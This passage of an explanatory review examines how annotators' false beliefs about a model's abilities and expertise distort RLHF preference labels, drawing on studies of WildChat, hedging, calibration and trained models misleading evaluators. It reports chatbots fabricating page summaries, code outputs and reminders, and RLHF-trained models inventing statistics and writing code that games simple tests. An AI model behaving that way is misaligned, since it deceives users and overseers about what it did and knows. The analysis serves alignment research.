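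A made-up example shows how a developer can correct for a flaw the evaluator missed. Valid code adds 1 to a block's score, which the developer has learned from other blocks, and a security flaw lowers the score by 3. The evaluator gives 1 to the block with the unnoticed flaw and −2 to the block with the obvious flaw. A developer who knows which flaw the evaluator missed can subtract the first score from the second, get −3 for the flaw, and correct the first block's score to −2. A developer who assumes that the evaluator saw both flaws has two blocks with the same description and different scores. The best fit is their average, −0.5, so this developer concludes that a flaw lowers the score by only 1.5.

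Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if every change in values that can't be detected from the scores is also harmless. This holds when the developer can build the true features of anything the system might do by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that annotators believed they saw. In practice, annotators must notice each possible kind of fault at least sometimes, though not every time. This requirement is fairly mild for security flaws but harder to meet for browsing, because an annotator who is sure that the model reads every link may never suspect that a summary is invented.

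A developer can fill some of the gaps with outside knowledge about people's values. If it is confident that annotators dislike an invented summary exactly as much as any other invented fact, it can use labels from other tasks to set the penalty for invented summaries.

The main theory assumes that annotators give numerical scores. Preference labels reveal only the differences between scores, so they determine the scores only up to a constant. Lang and Forré show that the unknown constant does not matter if feature strengths add up to the same total for every item, as in the browsing table, where each response has exactly one feature. They note that this condition typically fails for the internal features of a real language model. In those cases, the method has no guarantee for preference labels, which are the data developers mostly collect.

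### Covering a belief nobody has written down

Nobody has a list of the features that annotators use or a record of which ones they thought they saw. Lang and Forré therefore ask whether a developer could use a different model of the annotator instead of the true one. The developer's model *covers* the true model if, whatever the annotator's values are, it contains some set of values that gives the same true worth to every behaviour, and the same score to everything the annotator judged, as the true model does.

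A model that covers the true one and is complete provably works just as well as the true one. If the developer finds any values in its own model that reproduce the annotators' scores, those values will give the right worth for every possible behaviour. The developer doesn't have to find out which features the annotators had in mind.

For example, an annotator may judge responses by one broad feature, such as whether the language model did the job honestly. The developer's model may instead track whether the language model opened a page, whether its summary contradicts the page, and whether it claims to have read the page. The developer's model covers the annotator's if the broad feature is a weighted sum of the narrow ones, and the same weights apply both to what actually happened and to what the annotator believed had happened.

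A more detailed model is more likely to cover the truth, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as a simpler one. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares, which an evaluator watches from below. The evaluator can't tell some mirror-image positions apart. If the model allows a separate reward for every position, adding a point for pressing in one of these positions and subtracting a point in its mirror image leaves the evaluator's scores unchanged. When they required mirror images to have equal rewards, the ambiguity disappeared.

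One proposal for real systems is to take the features from inside a large AI model. The developer would need two sets of features, one for what really happened and one for what the annotator believed had happened. The model would compute the first set from the full record. To get the second, the developer might prompt the model to imitate a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The developer would then fit the values to the second set and apply them to the first.

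A simpler proposal covers cases where the annotator only lacked information. The developer trains the reward model on the labels using only what the annotator saw, then gives it the full record when it scores new responses. In the browsing example, the reward model would learn from the two texts alone, and during scoring its input would also include a log of the pages the language model had opened.

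Lang and Forré tested none of this and call simulating the annotator's beliefs the most speculative part. The method depends on the model's internal features, which may still represent the truth even when the model writes like a mistaken person. The method also can't work if the simulated annotator's assumptions don't match those of real annotators. For example, if real annotators assume the model has web access but the simulated annotator knows it doesn't, the labels would be misinterpreted just as they are in ordinary RLHF.

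### What programmers asked of a chatbot without tools

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025, revised 2026), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues looked for mistaken assumptions of this kind in real conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It couldn't access the web, run code, handle anything other than text or remember earlier conversations, so any request that required one of these abilities relied on something the chatbot lacked.

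The team used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, then annotated the candidates by hand. After they removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained. Of these, 450 contained at least one request that assumed the model had an ability it lacked. Most of these fell into four groups.

| Presupposed ability | Conversations | Share with an explicit correction |
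|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25.3% |
| Working as a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |

Only 8 conversations presupposed memory of an earlier session. The chatbot's replies contained an explicit correction, meaning a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access", in 30.7% of all 450 conversations. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because a search for fixed phrases misses gentler warnings, such as a note that the code may need changes to suit the actual web page.

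In other conversations, the chatbot wrote as though it had done what the user asked. It gave "key points" from a linked page, but they described a different method from the one on the page. It presented output as "the result of running the above code". When a user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389, it wrote a program and gave what it called the output, which included two numbers that weren't on the list. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot said it had set one for 2 p.m.

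The reminder example shows how the timing of feedback can matter. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after the confirmation rewards the model for a reminder that will never come, and the rating is already in the data by the time the user notices.

Some users noticed when the chatbot made things up. One who had linked to an article replied "what are you talking about?" when the summary was about something else. Another asked for random numbers in a chess-like game, grew suspicious, and got the chatbot to state that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". People who catch a fabrication can rate it lower, so not every invented answer is rewarded.

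O'Brien and colleagues found that the same chatbot sometimes replied that it couldn't open links and sometimes invented a reply as if it had. A developer collecting preference labels who sampled two responses to one of these requests could easily have got a pair like A and B.

The belief in web access also seemed to last. The team treated each IP address as a rough proxy for one user. Of the 144 addresses that sent a request presupposing web access, 26 did so in more than one conversation, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all such conversations. The 62 requests for images and other non-text output each came from a different address. One explanation is that users can easily see when a picture is missing but not when a summary is invented, so only those who wanted pictures learned that the model couldn't do what they asked. But users who get an open refusal may simply leave, which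 would produce the same pattern, and O'Brien and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

The study supports only part of the argument about labels. Nobody in it chose between responses, so it has no preference labels and can't show whether beliefs distort them. The team also had to infer beliefs from what people typed. Someone who pastes in a link may be testing the chatbot, and some users seem to have copied in a whole homework assignment, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, without considering what a chatbot could do. The team dropped several kinds of request because their meaning was too uncertain. For example, the team couldn't agree on whether a person who asks if some code "works" expects the chatbot to run it.

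The counts are also minimums, since the screening will have missed some cases, and they come from people writing Python in 2023 and 2024. The comparison between correction rates needs some care because, in all four groups in the table except reading web pages, the team left out users who seemed happy to receive a program instead of the thing itself. This makes refusals look more common in those three groups than they were.

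### What people say about lookup and memory

Interviews and surveys give more direct evidence of beliefs. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Of the respondents, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. A language model working without tools does neither. Annotators may well hold different beliefs from the general public, because they rate model responses for a living. But if their beliefs are similar, many of them think every answer has a source, and they would therefore favour a flat statement of fact over one that expresses doubt.

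In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked 19 ChatGPT users to explain how it produced its answers. Eight described a sort of super-searcher that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model that writes one word after another. Two participants believed that the model was personal to them. One had noticed the answers improving during a conversation, and the other didn't want to share her account in case someone else's messages spoiled the model's training.

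It is harder to say what the correct belief about memory is. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that "it remembers me" and "it remembers nothing" are both wrong, because they run together three places where information can sit:

- The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, hold a compressed form of the training data and don't change during ordinary use.
- The context is the text the model has in front of it, including the conversation so far, and the model can use it only while it fits.
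- The product may also keep records outside the model, such as a profile of the user, and insert parts of them into the context of a later conversation.

A model with fixed weights can greet a user by name because the product has put the name into its context. It can also lose information from earlier in the same conversation. Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez (2023), in *Memory Sandbox*, pointed out that conversations break down when users assume the model remembers text that no longer fits in its context, though their paper proposes a design and includes no user study. An annotator judging a very long conversation could easily make the same assumption and mark down a response for asking again about something that was no longer in the model's context.

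*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports four kinds of answer from interviews with 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some participants thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one dialogue. Others thought the company adds their conversations to the training data, so that the memory becomes part of the model. A third group thought the system accumulates or summarises what they tell it, and one of them described it picking out important points and storing them separately. The rest said they didn't know, and even an AI researcher among the participants had never used the feature.

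The belief that the system picks out points and stores them is the closest to how such features work. The belief that memory lasts for only one dialogue is wrong about ChatGPT's memory feature but right about the chatbot in the WildChat study. Interviews with 18 people are too few to estimate how common each belief is among other users, and the researchers were interested in privacy, so they didn't ask anyone to compare responses. Still, the beliefs could lead to different labels. If a response begins "As you mentioned last week", an annotator who thinks memory ends with the dialogue has reason to think this is made up, while one who thinks the system keeps notes has reason to see it as helpful.

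Users assumed memory in only 8 of the 450 WildChat conversations, but this is weak evidence that people rarely assume it. Most requests for help with code don't need memory, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't count people who pasted in the relevant parts of an earlier conversation. The chatbot didn't always correct the assumption. When one user explained that their laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics, the chatbot asked whether they would like to continue.

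### True in the product, false in the annotation tool

Many assistants can now browse, run code and remember, so several of the beliefs that O'Brien and colleagues counted as misconceptions would be correct for a current product. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI and donated. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users. Of these, 84 followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detectable request.

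Whether an assistant has memory, web access or tools depends on how a company sets it up as well as on the model. OpenAI introduced a tool for running code in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and later turned it on by default. For a while, two people using ChatGPT could hold opposite beliefs about whether it ran code, and both be right. Annotators may see yet another version, because an annotation tool may run the model without web access or memory, or show only the final text without any record of what the model did.

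An annotator might compare two responses to a request for a cake recipe. One leaves out the nuts "because you told me you're allergic", and the other asks about allergies first. In a user's own account, the first response may draw on a stored entry and save the user some trouble. But if the annotation tool has no memory and the conversation doesn't mention allergies, the model has made the allergy up. A paid annotator who is used to such reminders from ChatGPT at home may still pick the first response, wrongly assuming that the model in the annotation tool has memory too.

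Even users rating their own conversations may struggle to tell a real memory from an invented one, since they asked for so few of the saved entries. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% went further, so a model may also accurately recall a poor inference.

Annotators can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model can't browse when it can. In a variant of the linked-page example, the model opens the page and summarises it correctly in response A, while response B wrongly states that the model can't open links. An annotator who learned about chatbots in 2023 may still think that none of them can browse. With the same values as before, this annotator thinks the summary is made up, scores the responses −3 and 0, and picks A only 5% of the time. An annotator who knew about the web access would pick A 95%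 of the time. Training on the first annotator's labels would teach the model to deny an ability it has.

No published study seems to have compared what annotators assume about browsing or memory with what their annotation tool provides, so we don't know which of these mistakes is more common. As more assistants gain an ability, fewer annotators will probably believe wrongly that a product has it, and more will know that products have it but wrongly assume that the annotation tool does too.

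Annotators who know what a model can do may still be wrong about what it did. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2025 report by the research organisation Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests". An annotator may correctly believe that a model has web access and still reward its summary of a page it never opened. The true belief about the model's abilities can make the false belief about what it did more likely. Lang and Forré's formula covers this case unchanged, because ε describes what the annotator thinks happened on this occasion.

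## Assumed expertise

When annotators know the answer to a question, they can reward the response that gets it right. Often they don't know it, and looking it up would take longer than the job allows, so they have to estimate how likely the model is to be right. Wording is one clue, because someone who says "it closed in 1911" usually knows more than someone who says "I think it closed in 1911". The difficulty of the question is another, because people who can do calculus can nearly always do long division. These clues work fairly well for people but less well for language models, so annotators who trust them can reward a response for knowledge the model doesn't have.

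Some of the evidence on assumed expertise comes from actual ratings and preference labels, which makes it stronger than the evidence on browsing and memory. But none of these studies both changed people's estimates of a model's knowledge and collected preference labels, so the effect of those estimates on the labels has to be inferred.

### What people read into "I think it's"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people interpret hedges, words that signal doubt, such as "I think it's" or "perhaps". The 25 participants imagined playing a trivia game with help from an AI agent named Marvin. Each saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities, with the first few words of Marvin's reply but not the answer. For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

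Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it began with something like "I'm certain it's", and just as often when it began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

Since there were no answers to judge, the opening words must have produced these differences. But the result doesn't show that people disliked the hedges. A hedge is meant to prompt people to look up a doubtful answer, and some participants may have been glad of the warning.

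The plain openings are more of a problem, because participants took the absence of doubt to mean that Marvin was sure. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine real models in 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, and found that they rarely expressed any level of confidence unless prompted to. A plain answer from one of them was therefore weak evidence of how sure the model was.

In a longer version of the game, participants saw complete answers and got feedback after each of 50 questions. If Marvin sounded confident only when it was right, people learned within about 20 questions to rely on nearly all its confident answers and almost none of its hedged ones. For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Its wording was reliable after that, but this group made the right decision on only 86% of the later questions, compared with 98% for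 a group that had seen Marvin hedge correct answers early on. Annotators probably correct their impressions more slowly than either group, because in many annotation tasks they never learn which answer was right.

### Hedges in chosen and rejected texts

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions about capitals, with opening phrases like Marvin's as the responses. It scored plain openings 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they imply that annotators would pick a plain response over a hedged one 99.7% of the time, and a confident one over a hedged one 94% of the time.

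The labels used to train that reward model were far more even. Across the four training datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Since each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, a text with a hedge was rejected about 53% of the time. Annotators didn't favour confident phrases either: these appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They won between 45% and 48% of the time, depending on how we read those percentages.

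It isn't clear why the reward model was so much harsher than the people. "I think it's" is a strange response without a city after it, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the model would score complete answers. Fitting the reward model may also have turned a slight preference into a strong rule.

Annotators may have rejected hedged texts simply because they were worse. When Zhou and colleagues had their nine models answer multiple-choice exam questions, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. We can estimate how much this could explain by imagining an annotator who ignores hedges, always recognises a correct answer, and compares one confident and one hedged answer drawn at random.

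- Only the confident answer is right 36% of the time (0.53 × 0.68).
- Only the hedged answer is right 15% of the time (0.32 × 0.47).
- Both are right or both are wrong the other 49% of the time, and the annotator tosses a coin.

This annotator picks the confident answer about 60% of the time. In the real datasets, annotators chose confident texts over hedged ones only 52% to 54% of the time. The difference in accuracy could therefore explain the whole preference, even if annotators recognised the better answer in only 20% to 40% of the cases where one answer was better.

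This calculation is limited because it uses accuracy on exam questions to explain choices between other texts, many of them summaries and conversations. Models also probably hedge more on hard questions, so some of the gap between 53% and 32% comes from differences between questions. The gap would be smaller within a preference pair, where both responses answer the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, but their data fit the more ordinary explanation about as well.

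An annotator who has noticed that hedged answers are more often wrong may mark them down for it. Their label shows a belief effect but no distortion, because the belief is true. The model can still earn more reward by deleting "I think" without correcting the answer. Once the model has dropped enough hedges, plain wording no longer indicates that an answer is likely to be right, and the annotator's belief becomes false.

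Zhou and colleagues found a change of this kind across stages of training. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without RLHF produced more hedges than confident phrases, while models with RLHF did the opposite. These models are now old, and a newer one may hedge more often and at more appropriate times. The same preference against hedging would then do more harm, because the lost hedges would have been more informative. Replacing annotators with model-written rubrics would not necessarily fix the problem, since those rubrics can also reward unsupported answers.

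### What the model's own probabilities add

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can measure how strongly it favoured its answer over the alternatives. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure of the model's confidence with the confidence of people who saw only its written explanation. Each of the 301 participants rated 40 answers for how likely they were to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini had answered trivia.

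Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers that get 70% confidence are correct. To measure the error, the researchers sorted answers into M groups by confidence and calculated

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, that group has an error of 0.3. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence in them. It appears here as a difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

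People had much larger errors than the models did. On the exam questions, they mostly trusted the answers too much. They also struggled to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time, while people's was higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. People did no better with GPT-4o-mini, the newest of the three models, than with GPT-3.5.

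The researchers chose questions to cover the models' confidence levels evenly, so participants probably saw more low-confidence answers than they would in ordinary use. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident, but the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

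In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Explanations that said "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, as they should. Longer explanations raised it but didn't help people identify correct answers. The same random-pair test gave 54% for long explanations and 57% for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", which is no real difference.

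Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length, so this misplaced confidence won't cancel out when an annotator compares them. An annotator may take three paragraphs of explanation as evidence of knowledge and prefer them to a single correct sentence. This effect on preferences is an inference, because the participants judged answers one at a time. People can also prefer longer answers because they find them more useful.

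The researchers then simulated a model that sounded unsure when its internal confidence was low and sure when it was high. People became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was a useful guide to their reliability, and readers could use it once the wording conveyed it. Labels that penalize every hedge would train a model to leave that information out.

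### Errors that a confident tone hides

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) comes closer to the work of annotators. The researchers instructed several models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked errors in the responses. Another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate which errors were actually present.

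Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones. The results for cautious responses are especially useful for testing whether people mark hedged text down because it is worse. By the researchers' count, cautious responses had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers reported more errors in them. So on factual accuracy, at least, the crowdworkers' lower opinion of the cautious responses was mistaken. (The researchers had designed the experiment and could presumably recognise the tone, so their own count isn't neutral.)

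Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which. Good responses may simply sound more assertive.

Another of their results suggests that a belief that a model which sounds sure probably knows may not fully explain these ratings. As an attention check, they included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these responses as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it influence how they judge the details. An annotator might dislike a timid response first and find errors in it afterwards. If so, telling annotators that a model's tone isn't evidence of what it knows might not change their labels much.

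Factual errors also had a surprisingly small effect on the quality ratings, far smaller than the effect of refusals to answer. An annotator who notices a mistake may still prefer the response that contains it.

This may affect trained models. Llama 2 13B, whose developers had used a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But this was only one model, the others were trained differently, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

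### More approval for the same number of right answers

A stronger test is to run RLHF and see what happens to the wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and one that wrote programs. People then judged whether responses were correct without knowing whether they came from before or after training.

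| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong responses approved before RLHF | Wrong responses approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, preference labels from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models, so the middle row starts from ordinary users' preference labels. In the top row, people's judgements after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

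The evaluators made an effort both before and after RLHF. They used all of their three minutes on the passages, and after RLHF they took slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read carefully in three minutes. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on a reward for true correctness, wrong responses misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

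The wrong responses became more convincing in several ways. Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained one did it better. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

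Beliefs about the model explain only some of this. The evaluator who accepted the statistics presumably assumed that they had a real source, and might have rejected the answer after learning how often the model invents evidence. But a program that passes every test an evaluator can think of would fool them whoever wrote it. The researchers also used the two tests as a stand-in for human judgement, so the programming model's reward didn't come from people.

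Wen and colleagues showed that training on an imperfect proxy for correctness, including one built from real preference labels, can make a model's errors more persuasive. They didn't vary what evaluators believed about the model, so any role those beliefs played is an inference. The models were also very small by current standards. Thorough automatic tests avoid much of the problem for programs, but they don't help an annotator who has three minutes to read a long document and judge an argument about it.

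### Hard for a person, easy for a machine

Annotators can form an expectation before they read a word of the response, just by looking at the question. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge how hard a task is for an AI partly by how hard it is for a person:

$$\text{perceived AI difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{human difficulty} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{true AI difficulty}$$

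At λ = 0 a person sees the machine's difficulties as they are, and at λ = 1 they see only human ones.

To test this, they took 414 mathematics problems from an international school test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, and its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found them. For every 10-point rise in the share of adults who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's chance by 3.2 points, although the right adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero. A speaker on the podcast Colloquy summarised the result by saying that people overestimate AI on the easier problems and underestimate it on the harder ones.

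Dreyfuss and Raux also predicted how people would react to mistakes. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 20% (the figures are invented). You meet one of them, with an equal chance of either. If the student fails an easy problem, the chance that you have met the strong one drops from 50% to 14%, because the strong student fails such problems 5% of the time and the weak one 30%. If the student fails a hard problem, the chance drops only to 33%. It therefore makes sense to lose more confidence in a student who fails an easy problem. Participants did the same with ChatGPT when it failed problems that people find easy. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so failing an easy one was no stronger a sign of low ability than failing a hard one.

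A field experiment extended this to written advice. Current and expecting parents saw real but useless answers from a chatbot about pregnancy and childcare. Some answers misunderstood the question as a person might, while others were less reasonable. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, but advice on brands of baby food is bizarre. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the less reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the less reasonable answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable ones. The chatbot was generally good, and the Colloquy speaker said 95% of its answers were helpful.

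If annotators react the same way, they would favour humanlike mistakes among equally wrong responses. Training would then reduce the bizarre errors, which are easy to notice, and leave the plausible ones. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't measure this, since the parents in their study chose whether to use a chatbot and didn't compare responses for training.

### One good answer as evidence for the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise from a single answer. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

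For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, they didn't treat a correct answer about a sitcom as evidence of skill at arithmetic. They did revise their estimates when the questions seemed related, and a program trained on the judgements predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Some of these generalisations failed badly. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, which raised people's confidence that it would solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got the second problem wrong.

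The researchers then used the program's imitation of human expectations to score eight models on how predictable they were:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's estimate of the chance that it will. A larger α gives more weight to doubting answers that turn out wrong. The researchers averaged the score and scaled it between 0 and 1. When mistakes and successes counted equally, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569, but it did worst, at 0.379, when a mistake counted 99 times as much as a success.

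The paper presents this reversal as a warning that more capable models can invite false confidence, but the differences are slight. Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest score in the second case, at only 0.392. When α is 99, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt a model's answers to the questions it will get wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 63% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%. The better supported finding is that, for every one of these models, people expected success on questions the model got wrong.

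People may also assume that an AI's skill in one subject predicts its skill in others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, then estimated how another person or an AI had done on the same questions. Those who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Other participants learned the real scores after each of 16 rounds. The researchers had chosen AI systems whose results on each topic resembled those of the people, so these participants saw similar strengths and weaknesses whether they were judging a person or an AI. They still believed the AI's abilities in different topics were much more closely related than a person's.

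This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that people usually don't generalise from one question to another, but the two studies measured different things. Kelly's participants saw the results of 12 questions at a time, whereas a single answer can be weak evidence even for someone who thinks the AI has one general level of ability.

Kelly and colleagues also found some evidence against simple projection. People who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected other people to do badly too, but they hardly lowered their expectations of the AI. So people may predict a machine's performance from how hard the questions are for people in general, without using their own performance. The AI systems in this experiment predate today's chatbots, and most of the participants' ideas about AI probably do too.

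### Expecting the model to choose as we would

Some questions, such as how much risk to take with your savings, have no correct answer because they depend on what you want. When an assistant offers to handle such a decision, an annotator judging the offer has to guess what the assistant would do.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic choices, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, participants gave away 27 on average. They predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so about 10% of the time.

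The researchers measured where the average prediction fell between the average human choice and the model's:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|P - Y|}{|P - Y| + |P - X|}$$

P is the prediction, Y is GPT-4o's choice and X is the human choice. A score of 1 means the prediction matched the model, and 0 means it matched the people. The score for the shared tokens was 0.20, the highest of the nine, and the lowest was 0.08.

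People also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. For every extra token participants gave away themselves, they predicted GPT-4o would give about a third of a token more. Generous participants predicted generous choices from GPT-4o even in a problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. In a follow-up that September, different participants predicted other people's choices and projected their own preferences to a similar degree. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of AI projected less or predicted better.

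GPT-4o chose immediately, without reasoning in writing first, so a newer model might choose differently, which could easily change how far the average prediction is from the truth. He et al. expect self-projection to last longer. If a cautious person and a gambler each expect the same model to share their taste for risk, at least one of them will be wrong, however good the model is.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pick a health insurance plan. One response offers to choose a plan and sign the user up straight away, and the other first asks whether the user cares more about low monthly payments or cover for rare disasters. An annotator who assumes that the model would choose the same plan they would sees the question as a waste of time and prefers the first response. Training on such labels would teach assistants to ask less and act sooner, including for users with unusual preferences,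 who have the most to lose. He and colleagues didn't test this, but their participants did assume that the model would choose as they would.

### How a misjudged ability could reach a label

Researchers have shown directly that people judge a model's ability by human standards. Participants in the studies of difficulty and projected choices didn't give preference labels, so the effect of these judgments on the labels has to be inferred. Overrating both responses equally doesn't change which one an annotator prefers, so misjudging the model's ability affects the label only when something in the responses makes the error favor one over the other.

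A small slip can lead an annotator to choose the worse response. For example, one response to a tax question might state the right rule but add two small numbers wrongly in an aside, while another states the wrong rule but has no slips. An annotator who doesn't know the rule can spot only the arithmetic error. They would reasonably distrust an accountant who couldn't add, so they pick the second response, and the model learns the wrong rule.

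A hedge can also affect which response an annotator prefers, even when both give the same answer. In an invented example, an annotator values a correct plain answer at 1 and a correct hedged one at 0.5. They value a wrong plain answer at −3 and a wrong hedged one at −1, because the hedge at least warned the user. If p is the annotator's estimated probability that the answer is right, the plain version seems worth 4p − 3 and the hedged version 1.5p − 1.

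| Annotator's estimate that the answer is right | Plain version | Hedged version | Chance of picking the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, for a question people find easy | 0.80 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 82%, the model's true rate on both kinds | 0.28 | 0.23 | 51% |
| 60%, for a question people find hard | −0.60 | −0.10 | 38% |

This annotator doesn't object to hedges. But if the model is right 82% of the time on both easy and hard questions, as ChatGPT roughly was on the mathematics problems, their labels train it to sound less sure on questions that people find harder. Users could then learn from its hedges how hard a question is for a person, which they could often guess, but not how likely the model is to be wrong.

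Researchers could test this by showing annotators plain and hedged versions of the same answers and telling half of the annotators how often the model is right on each kind of question. If the informed annotators' choices no longer depended on how hard the questions are for people, the others' beliefs about the model distorted their labels. If both groups chose the same way, annotators may just find a hedge on an easy question odd, whatever they believe about the model.

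## Human-like wording and the knowledge that a machine wrote the text

A chatbot that opens with "Happy to help!" sounds more like a person than one that goes straight to the answer. Designers have often assumed that people prefer the more human wording. If annotators do too, RLHF should make models sound more human. But annotators also know that a machine wrote the text, and they may find an apology from a machine insincere.

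Large collections of preference labels show which tone annotators chose, but not what they believed. Several experiments changed what people believed about who wrote a text, then recorded which of two texts they picked. This is close to an ideal test of whether beliefs affect preferences, except that each pair contained one text by a person and one by a machine, while annotators usually compare two texts by machines.

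### A score for sounding human

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured tone with the help of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Their score, HumT, compares how likely a text s is after "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is after "it said":

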